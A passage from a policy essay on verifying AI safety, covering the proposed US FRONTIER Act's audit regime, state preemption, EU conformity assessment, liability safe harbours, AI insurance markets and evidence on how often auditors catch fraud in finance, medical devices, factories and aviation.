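After each IVO report, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the IVO has another seven to say whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department the IVO's opinion of the response and a summary of the findings. If the IVO later decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report that. If it finds that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable 90-day periods. Violating such an order could cost $10m a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in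 prison.

The bill is less clear about risks that are serious but not imminent. It penalises a developer for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but it doesn't list a penalty for leaving safeguards inadequate after the IVO has objected. Instead, the department would write rules on when developers must take corrective action, and those rules would largely determine whether an IVO's adequacy assessment is more than advice.

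The department could also raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some could fall outside the law, and Congress would have to act to cover them again.

### What federal law would replace

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law by stopping states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a three-year limit in the June proposal, but the July bill's preemption has no end date.

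Illinois's audit seems to be exactly what the clause targets, although lawyers could dispute whether a law already in force imposes "new" obligations. States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers, which would normally include negligence and product liability. They could also regulate companies that use AI, so a state could require our insurer to have its claims system audited. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers to collect the federal penalties.

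Supporters of preemption want one set of rules. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But Davis Wright Tremaine consider the California, New York and Illinois laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. So the cost to frontier developers of complying with all three is a fairly weak argument for preemption so far. It would become stronger if other states required audits with different scopes or methods.

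The bill's timing is a better reason for caution. Preemption has no separate start date, so it would presumably apply at once. If Congress passed the bill on March 1, 2027, Illinois might never be able to enforce its 2028 audits, while the first federal compliance audits would not be due until March 2028. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the department first licensed one with capacity to take on the work, so if that happened in December 2027, they could wait until December 2028. If the department never licensed one, the duty would never begin, but the states would still have lost their power to require audits.

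Illinois can already avoid duplication another way, by accepting compliance with a federal law instead of its own if the federal law is at least substantially equivalent, including on audits. A developer that chose this option and broke the federal rules would also violate the Illinois Act. Under another bill before the Illinois General Assembly, a developer could similarly meet one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by safety rules under the EU AI Act.

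The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. In mid-September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) predicted that there would be no vote on AI regulation soon. Two days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached the floor. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that November's midterm results won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

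### Who certifies a system in the EU

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality, human oversight and risk management. In most cases the developer does the assessment without an outside auditor.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
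|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and most other listed uses | The developer |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, if the developer has fully applied official EU technical standards | The developer, or an outside body if the developer prefers |
| Biometric systems, if it has not done so or no such standards exist | An outside body |
| AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices | Usually the outside body that approves the product |

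A developer that assesses its own system checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration that the system complies, and attaches the EU's CE mark. If our insurer used a system to decide claims for a public health scheme, the mark would show that the developer believed the system complied, but not that anyone else had checked it.

The outside assessors, called notified bodies, can ask for more tests of a biometric system or run their own. They can examine the training data and, if nothing else is enough, the model itself. Their certificate for such a system lasts up to four years, but they must carry out periodic audits during that time, and substantial changes to the system require a new assessment.

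Lawmakers allowed self-assessment for practical reasons: few outside bodies had experience with AI, and requiring all developers to use them could have delayed many ordinary products. Public authorities can also investigate a system after it is on sale. The weakness of self-assessment is that developers must judge their own systems, for example whether one is accurate enough to decide who receives benefits. The delayed technical standards could make that judgement easier to check.

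The EU Act has no conformity assessment for the most powerful general-purpose models, but their developers must evaluate and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can investigate. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers should also use independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the California and New York laws and parts of the EU Act as mainly requiring developers to assess and disclose their own risks, and the Illinois law as a step from disclosure to verification.

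### Audit reports in court

An audit can change the outcome of a lawsuit even when the audit law gives victims no right to sue. Suppose an auditor reports in 2028, under Illinois law, that a developer often skips its promised hacking tests. The developer ignores the warning, and in 2029 its model breaks into a hospital's systems. If the hospital sues for negligence, it could use the published part of the report to help show that the developer knew about the problem, and it could ask the court to order the developer to disclose the rest. The report's exemption from public records requests wouldn't prevent such an order, because it covers records held by the state, not the developer's own copy.

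Illinois courts generally treat a violation of a law designed to protect life or property as evidence of negligence that the defendant has to answer. The hospital could argue that the audit law is one of these laws. It would still have to show that the skipped tests would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have prevented the attack. A favourable audit report would help the developer, but under US law, complying with safety rules usually doesn't prove that a company was careful enough.

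This gives the developer a strong reason to fix whatever the auditor finds, and also a reason to keep the auditor from finding much or writing it down. A developer can't legally avoid an Illinois audit, but it can agree to a narrow method and use its right to restrict the auditor's notes. Those restrictions protect real secrets, but they also leave fewer documents for someone who sues later.

Lawmakers could respond by keeping audit findings out of court. Some US states did this for companies' audits of their own environmental compliance. Companies could then be more candid, but victims could lose their best evidence. The federal Environmental Protection Agency has opposed such secrecy and instead reduces penalties, often greatly, for companies that find violations themselves, report them promptly and correct them. A similar rule for AI would reward developers for acting on a bad report,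 whereas keeping the report secret would also protect developers that ignored it.

### Trading lawsuits for audits

A safe harbour goes further by protecting a company from some or all liability if it meets certain conditions. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed one for AI in 2025. As introduced, the bill would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems, and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The FRONTIER Act also relies on approved private bodies but doesn't offer developers this defence. An IVO would be largely immune from lawsuits, but the developer it assessed could still be sued.

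Since 2018, a related law in Ohio has given companies a defence when people sue them for carelessness after a data breach, provided their cybersecurity programme follows a recognised framework. The law doesn't require an outside audit, so a company may have to prove in court that it followed the framework.

Supporters of safe harbours say that developers currently can't know what a court will consider reasonable care, and that juries may judge an old decision by what became known later. With a certificate, a careful developer would know in advance that it had done enough. Certification would also encourage companies to volunteer for audits and to give auditors the access they need. Opponents reply that victims would lose compensation, and that a certified company would have little reason to take precautions its auditor hadn't thought of.

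The insurer's numbers help show when each side is right. Its system causes $8m of harm a year, and a $2m improvement would halve that. Suppose an audit costs $500,000 and a company that passes can't be sued at all. A strict auditor requires the improvement, while a lenient one requires nothing useful. The insurer chooses whatever costs it least, and the table shows the resulting yearly harm.

| Chance that a wronged patient recovers her loss | No safe harbour | Safe harbour with a strict audit | Safe harbour with a lenient audit |
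|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8m | $8m | $8m |
| 40% | $8m | $4m | $8m |
| 80% | $4m | $4m | $8m |

At 5%, the insurer expects to pay patients only $400,000 a year, so it won't spend $500,000 or more to avoid lawsuits. A voluntary safe harbour therefore achieves nothing when people rarely sue successfully, as with decisions that nobody can check. If a legislature wants audits in those cases, it has to require them, as Illinois does for frontier developers.

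At 40%, the strict audit works as its supporters hope. Liability alone would not lead the insurer to buy the improvement, but the insurer will spend $2.5m on the audit and improvement together to avoid $3.2m in expected payments. At 80%, the insurer would have bought the improvement anyway, so the safe harbour only takes away the $3.2m that patients would have recovered and the insurer's reason to reduce the remaining $4m of harm.

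A lenient audit never helps in this example, and at 80% it doubles the harm. The insurer would save $2m a year, four times the auditor's fee, by finding a lenient auditor instead of a strict one. A safe harbour makes shopping for a lenient auditor more profitable, so it needs stronger protection for auditors' independence than an ordinary audit law does. It also needs a test of whether the developer's framework is adequate, because a developer that can earn immunity by following its own rules has an incentive to write easy ones.

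Legislators could limit the damage by making the protection partial. A court might presume that a certified company was careful, but let the victim prove otherwise, and withdraw the presumption if the company had misled its auditor. The insurer in this example buys the improvement whenever patients have more than a 50% chance of recovering their losses. Even an insurer with a lenient auditor would buy it if the presumption lowered that chance from 80% to 60%, but not if the chance fell to 40%.

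## Insurers as monitors of AI risk

A company that remains liable for its AI system can pay an insurer to bear the cost. Our health insurer would then buy liability cover from another insurer, its underwriter. If a patient proves that the system wrongly refused her claim, the underwriter pays her.

The underwriter has its own reason to check the system, because it has to pay for the system's mistakes. An auditor, by contrast, might gain $500,000 by passing a bad system. The underwriter can test the system before selling a policy, charge more if the results are bad, insist on safeguards, and refuse to pay if the health insurer broke the policy's terms.

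Insurers have done such checking before. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recount that property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment. (The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance.) Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers often have better information than the government and could do better at giving people reasons to take care. In one of their examples, most home buyers can't tell how well a house would withstand a fire or an earthquake, but an insurer that covers thousands of houses can learn which ones do.

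### Premiums that reward care

Insurance can also make customers careless, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Whether it outweighs the benefit of the underwriter's checking depends largely on how the underwriter sets the premium.

Suppose 80% of wronged patients recover their losses. The health insurer then expects to pay them $6.4m a year, or $3.2m if it spends $2m on the improved system. The underwriter charges what it expects to pay out, plus $500,000 for its own costs.

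| Arrangement | Yearly cost without the improvement | Yearly cost with it | Does the health insurer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $6.4m | $5.2m | Yes |
| Premium depends on which system it uses | $6.9m | $5.7m | Yes |
| Same premium for either system | $6.9m | $8.9m | No |
| Same premium for either system, but the health insurer pays a quarter of each claim | $6.9m | $8.1m | No |

A flat premium removes the health insurer's incentive to buy the improvement, because the underwriter keeps all the savings. Making the health insurer pay part of each claim restores some of that incentive, but the improvement would be worth buying only if the health insurer paid more than 62.5% of each claim, and the policy would then give little protection.

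Flat premiums also drive away careful customers, a problem called adverse selection. If half of the underwriter's customers had the improved system, it could charge all of them $5.3m. The careful half would pay $5.3m to insure expected losses of $3.2m, so some would go without cover. As they left, the premium would rise towards $6.9m.

### Insurance needs liability

Even a perfectly accurate premium reflects only the liability that the insured actually faces. If only 5% of wronged patients recovered their losses, as in the earlier example, the improved system still wouldn't be worth buying.

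In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) comment on a report that had recommended encouraging insurance. They argue that a company has no reason to buy cover if it doesn't expect to be liable. Forcing it to buy cover wouldn't solve the problem, they argue, because premiums would stop tracking risk if gaps in the law, safe harbours or weak enforcement let companies avoid paying for the harm they caused.

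I think they are right, and the argument is strongest for unverifiable outputs, because undiscovered harm doesn't affect the underwriter's profits or statistics.

Expanding liability would give insurers more to monitor, but liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's own health insurance already covers, as the law professor Mark Geistfeld points out in an abstract reproduced by LexBlog. Customers ultimately pay for both policies, so strict liability could leave them worse off if it improved safety only slightly.

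### What happened in cyber insurance

Even with liability in place, an underwriter needs data on past losses and a way to measure how careful each customer is. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that underwriters will have either for many AI systems. Their main evidence is cyber insurance, which they say has largely failed to reduce customers' risk.

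Cyber insurers began with little data because companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data. They later built their own claims records, but attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to measure how careful their customers were. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had configured its safeguards. Most premiums therefore varied with the customer's revenue or industry but not with its precautions. An insurer that wanted a more thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor.

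Cyber insurers also didn't know which safeguards worked best. Their files often didn't record what protections a victim had in place, partly because the lawyers they hired to oversee investigations feared that the information would come out in court. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers helped customers limit their liability without making attacks much less likely. They expect similar results for many AI risks, but not for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and may be frequent enough to provide good data.

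Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they agree on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press also credits insurers' caution with helping to make that safeguard standard. AI underwriters needn't wait for losses to accumulate, because they can cheaply test a live system by attacking it, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor.

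Trout adds that crude premiums can still discourage excessive use of a risky system. If the underwriter charged our health insurer $69 for each claim the AI decided, the health insurer would have people decide any claim they could handle for less. But this works only if the premium rises with the use of AI. A premium based on revenue, as in much of cyber insurance, would stay the same however many claims the system handled.

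Trout largely agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about the lawyers. He proposes requiring more disclosure and making companies liable for AI catastrophes without proof of negligence, so that they gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

The best evidence for Trout's view comes from older kinds of insurance. Trout and colleagues describe how malpractice insurers and US anaesthetists pooled claims records and used them to develop safer practices. Anaesthetists who adopted these practices paid 15–25% less for cover. Deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment contributed to the fall, but the project shows that insurers can improve safety when they share data and reward care. Deaths under anaesthesia are also harder to overlook than wrongful refusals, which made the project easier.

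### When one model fails everywhere

Insurance is cheapest when customers' losses are independent, because many customers are unlikely to have a bad year at the same time. Suppose an underwriter insures 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1m in a year. If the losses are independent, the underwriter expects to pay $10m a year, and $20m will cover all the claims in about 99.8% of years.

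Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and they lose money only when that model fails. The underwriter still pays an average of $10m a year, but it pays nothing in most years and $1bn in one year out of 100, so it needs access to the full $1bn. If investors want 8% a year for putting that capital at risk, the premium rises from about $11,000 per company to more than $80,000. Finding more customers who use the model doesn't help, since each of them adds another $1m to the same loss.

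Real losses would fall between these extremes, but the AI market is concentrated. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. A single failure within one company can also lead to many claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI inspection system that passes an entire defective production run, causing thousands of identical claims.

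One response, which Trout and colleagues recommend for now, is to exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. This would make cover more affordable but leave our health insurer exposed to the failures it is least able to prevent. The underwriter would also need good logs to tell whether the model or the health insurer's own settings caused a loss.

The policy should also state what counts as a single loss. If one bad dataset causes 1,000 wrongful refusals costing $8,000 each, a policy that pays up to $1m per loss might pay $8m or only $1m, depending on whether a court counts 1,000 losses or one. Billions of dollars depended on a similar question after the September 11 attacks, when insurers disputed whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

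### The market in 2026

Most older business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover its mistakes by default. Trout and colleagues estimate that such "silent" cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. An underwriter that doesn't know it is insuring an AI system won't price the risk or inspect the system.

US insurers are moving to exclude AI from coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). The definition of generative AI, reproduced in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*,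 includes any trained system with "the ability to create content or responses", so a court might have to decide whether a recommendation to refuse treatment is a response.

It is hard to tell how many policies contain these exclusions. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, cites a review that found 2,369 exclusion records in 49 states, but these are regulatory filings, not policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. AIG, one of the insurers that filed, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. In Britain, some insurers are instead adding explicit AI cover, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

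Specialist policies for AI risks are small. CSIS, a Washington think tank, puts their upper limits at $25m to $50m per customer. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a single copyright case. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because insurers were already paying some claims under existing policies and a dedicated market would develop.

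Some specialist insurance products come close to the ideal of a premium that depends on how careful the customer is. The German company Munich Re offers one in which the underwriter and customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays out if the system misses the target. This could work for our health insurer's decisions on lapsed policies, but not for its refusals of rehabilitation stays, because nobody could establish the error rate for those.

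Other underwriters rely on certification. Fortune (2025) reported on the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, which combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Customers must pass quarterly performance tests with set pass marks. The international standard ISO 42001 requires reliability testing but sets no pass mark, according to a comparison by Trout and colleagues. Audits tied to insurance in this way also provide data for pricing. A certifier has a reason to be strict if it bears much of the resulting losses, but insurers often pass risk on to others. Cyber insurers, for example, pay about half their premiums to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies.

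### Compulsory cover and the nuclear model

Compulsory insurance could help when a developer couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. The developer with $1bn in the earlier example had a 1% chance of causing $10bn of harm, and under strict liability it refused to spend $8m to halve that chance. If it had to insure the full $10bn, the same precaution could cut its premium by about $50m, so the developer would take it. But requiring only $300m of cover would not increase the developer's incentive, because it already stood to lose $1bn.

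No private insurer is likely to offer $10bn of cover to one AI developer. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power and responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Today the operator of a large nuclear plant must carry $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute up to about $158m per reactor, which would raise roughly $15bn. The Act caps the industry's liability at the sum of these two amounts, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate victims for any losses above the cap.

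Nuclear companies share the cost of accidents, which gives them a reason to monitor each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up a body that inspects plants and accredits training. They also formed a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, that gives safer plants a discount. Serious incidents have since become much rarer, but government inspectors also became stricter after the accident, so it is difficult to say how much insurance contributed.

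Nuclear insurers also priced a rare danger with little data. By the 1970s they estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which Trout says was roughly right, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000 years. This gives some reason to expect that insurers can price AI risk, although nuclear reactors changed far more slowly than AI models do.

The liability cap is the main weakness of the nuclear model. Once the damage from an accident passes $15bn, the companies lose no more even if it grows ten times worse. Lawmakers accepted this because private companies wouldn't build reactors while facing unlimited losses. AI developers are already building their systems without a cap, so the case for giving them one is weaker.

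CSIS recommends preparing a similar layered system for AI, with government money covering losses beyond what the industry's own money can cover. It also warns that about a hundred reactors at known sites, all under one regulator, are very different from a model embedded in thousands of businesses. This objection applies more to operators' everyday losses than to catastrophes caused by frontier developers, who are at least as easy to identify as reactor owners.

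*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a narrow mandate of this kind. A few major developers would have to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, and couldn't satisfy the rule by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout thinks insurers can do the most good here because developers racing each other neglect rare disasters. If five developers had to fund a $20bn pool, each would owe up to $4bn for a rival's accident, so they would have a strong reason to inspect each other. But they would have an equally strong commercial reason to keep their own secrets from inspectors.

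Investors could supply some of the money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests requiring developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into safe assets and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose the money if a defined catastrophe occurred. Because they would pay in at the start, the funds would be available even if the catastrophe bankrupted the developer. Investors would still need a way to judge how careful the developer was. If its payments didn't depend on its level of care, the bond, like a flat premium, would not reward it for becoming more careful.

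## How well audits catch failures outside AI

Insurers that price AI risk and investors who buy catastrophe bonds rely on someone's examination of the developer. AI audits are new, but auditors have examined company accounts, factories and medical devices for decades. Their record suggests how much outsiders can find when they have clear rules and experience.

### Who finds fraud

External auditors find few of the frauds that come to light. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), based on a survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases they had investigated in which people defrauded their own employers. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal auditors 15% and management reviews 13%. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* (2026) gives a combined figure of 17% for internal and external audits, which leaves about 2% for external auditors,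 although 83% of the organisations had external audits of their accounts.

The comparison is a little unfair to the auditors. About 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's property, with a median loss of $100,000, and auditors of a large company's accounts aren't looking for errors that small. Only 6% involved falsified accounts. The frauds that external auditors found had a median loss of $334,000, compared with $138,000 for those exposed by tips.

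Auditors have a slightly better record on major frauds at large companies. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750m in assets. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, regulators outside finance 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%.

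Employees often learn about a fraud in the course of their work, while an outsider has to search for it. Financial rewards also encourage reporting. People who report fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of the money the government recovers. Such cases are common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with only 14% in other industries. Auditors have an incentive not to expose fraud, because those who did were more likely to lose the client and didn't noticeably gain others.

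The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Dyck and colleagues link the rise to a 2002 standard that gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. The scandals probably made auditors more careful too, but auditors seem to have been missing frauds they could have found.

### Frauds that nobody finds

These figures cover only the frauds that someone discovered. To estimate how many stay hidden, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US listed companies. After Enron failed in 2001, all of them needed new auditors, and journalists and investors were suspicious of them. If this scrutiny exposed every existing fraud at Andersen's former clients, and those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, then

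share of frauds normally detected = share of other companies exposed ÷ share of Andersen clients exposed

For example, if fraud was exposed at 3% of Andersen's clients and 1% of other companies, only a third of the frauds at other companies came to light. The actual estimates range from 29% to 52%, depending on the type of misconduct, with a best estimate of 33%. The researchers conclude that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

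The assumption that Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies looks reasonable, since they appeared no more fraudulent on any of eight measures for 1998–2000. If some of their frauds stayed hidden even after 2001, the true detection rate is lower than the estimate. It could also be higher, because nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections to defensible accounts, and lawyers may have found it easier to win settlements from companies already under suspicion.

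An estimated 47% of all securities frauds are detected. If auditors expose 10% of the detected cases, they find only about 5% of all securities frauds.

### Inspecting the auditors

Each year the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, re-examines a selection of completed audits. Its most serious type of finding is that a firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) found such deficiencies in three of 64 audits, but it points out that the accounts may still be correct in such cases.

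In 2025, PCAOB inspectors found faults in 8% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms combined, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023 (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). The rates for the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34% and 33%. For audits of brokerage firms, the rate was 66% (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*). The PCAOB chooses many audits because they look risky, so the rates for all audits are probably lower.

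The fall to 8% might reflect gentler inspections rather than better audits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that a drop this large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. The PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement but did not publish one for this drop. Its disciplinary actions also fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

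On the other hand, Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* gives a rate of 12% for the same four firms in 2020, so 8% is not wildly different. Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps draft findings confidential. An independent team could do so by reinspecting a random sample of the same audits, as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat.

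### The implant maker's missing gel

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. About 300,000 women received them, and about a quarter of the implants that surgeons later removed had ruptured, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts that the French health ministry advised all the women to have the implants removed as a precaution.

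An assessment of PIP's quality system by the German certifier TÜV Rheinland allowed PIP to put the EU's CE mark on its implants. PIP's staff hid the evidence of the cheaper gel before each of TÜV's annual audits. TÜV argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

A laboratory test of one implant from a hospital shelf might have exposed the fraud. But the auditors could also have found strong evidence without leaving PIP's offices. PIP's accounts showed that it had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it was making, and none in 2004. Each document may have looked fine by itself, so the auditors needed to compare the purchases with the production figures.

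Courts disagreed for a decade about what TÜV should have done. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. German courts also rejected a patient's claim, but asked the EU's Court of Justice how far a certifier's duties go. That court ruled in 2017 that certifiers have no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices, but must investigate further if they have evidence that a device may not comply (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*).

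France's highest civil court applied this rule in 2018. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019) explains that a certifier with such evidence should inspect the devices, check the manufacturer's purchases of raw materials and visit unannounced. French appeal courts still disagreed in 2021 about whether TÜV had received any warning. The Versailles court found that it had not, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*, while the Paris court found that it had and held it liable.

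In May 2023 the Cour de cassation (2023) ruled that the missing gel should have alerted TÜV's auditors, because they had access to the accounts. It also limited how far back the blame could go. One appeal court had blamed the certifier for PIP's use of the CE mark from April 2001, but the Cour de cassation noted that the same appeal court had found that the fraud began only in late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004.

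So a certifier doesn't have to test every product, but it can't ignore inconsistent figures. Our insurer's auditors could compare figures in the same way. If physicians supposedly spend half an hour on each of 5,000 refusals a year, the work should take 2,500 hours. If the payroll shows only 200 hours, they are spending less than two and a half minutes on each. The auditors would know that the review was a formality without judging any of the refusals.

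EU law now requires more of certifiers than the courts did. Its 2017 medical device rules require them to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products.

### A certificate three weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Many workers couldn't escape because the windows were barred and exits were locked. About three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. RINA had relied on a short inspection by a local firm. Workers later told *The New York Times* that managers knew about inspections in advance and coached them to lie.

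A Pakistani court ruled in 2020 that the fire was arson and sentenced two men to death for it. A factory inspector could not have been expected to predict arson, but needs no special expertise to check whether exits are locked, and locked exits are deadly however a fire starts.

An announced visit mainly shows how a factory operates when its managers expect inspectors. Auditors of AI can partly avoid this problem if the operator keeps good logs. For example, an insurer could tell its physicians to take their time with approvals during the week of an audit, but the auditors could check how long approvals took in a randomly chosen week six months earlier.

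Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied what makes inspectors report more problems in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). They analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories around the world. Auditors reported fewer violations when

- they had audited the same factory before;
- the team had less training or experience;
- the team was all male;
- the factory paid for the audit instead of its customer.

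The companies didn't assign auditors at random, so some of these differences may reflect which factories got which auditors. The finding about who pays is more credible because the Gujarat experiment had a similar result. The finding about repeat visits concerns individual auditors, so an AI developer could keep an audit firm that already knows its systems while the firm rotates the people it sends.

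Ibanez and Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), found that food safety inspectors cited fewer violations in later inspections on the same day, and in inspections that might make them finish late. An auditor reading claim files might tire in the same way and miss more errors towards the end of the pile. Reading the files in random order would at least keep the missed errors from being concentrated in one type of claim.

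### Safety approval inside Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused a new flight-control system, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on its behalf. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had eventually delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

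Delegation gives a regulator access to people who know the product far better than its own staff do. The FAA had relied on it for decades while flying became much safer, so it can work. But the authorised employees still worked for Boeing, and 39% of those who responded to a 2016 company survey said they had felt undue pressure, according to a 2020 US House committee report.

The committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several of the authorised employees knew about the test, but none told the FAA.

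Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful, and some of the key FAA officials didn't know. They had assessed a weaker system than the one that went into service. AI audits can also go out of date when the product changes, but in this case the regulator was relying on the people who knew about the change to report it.

Congress responded in December 2020 by giving the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it and prohibiting companies from interfering with those employees' work. Neither change makes the employees who do this work at Boeing independent of the company. The same weakness exists when developers certify their own high-risk systems under the EU AI Act.

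### Failures that audits prevent

A low detection rate doesn't prove that audits fail, because audits may also deter wrongdoing. Suppose 100 companies would commit fraud if nobody audited them. If audits deter 50 of them and auditors catch one of the other 50, the detection rate is 2%. The rate is also 2% if audits deter none of them and auditors catch two.

ACFE's survey can't distinguish between these cases because it includes only organisations that suffered a fraud. Organisations that used surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000, compared with $149,000 for the rest, and discovered the fraud in eight months instead of 16. This is consistent with surprise audits deterring fraud and detecting it sooner, but organisations that pay for them are probably more careful in other ways.

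Better evidence comes from outside finance. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by the economist Benjamin Olken, studied about 600 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road. The government normally audited around 4% of such projects, but Olken had officials tell randomly chosen villages in advance that an audit was certain. Engineers then dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and compared its cost with the village's accounts. The share of spending that went missing was eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit, although much of the money spent there still went missing.

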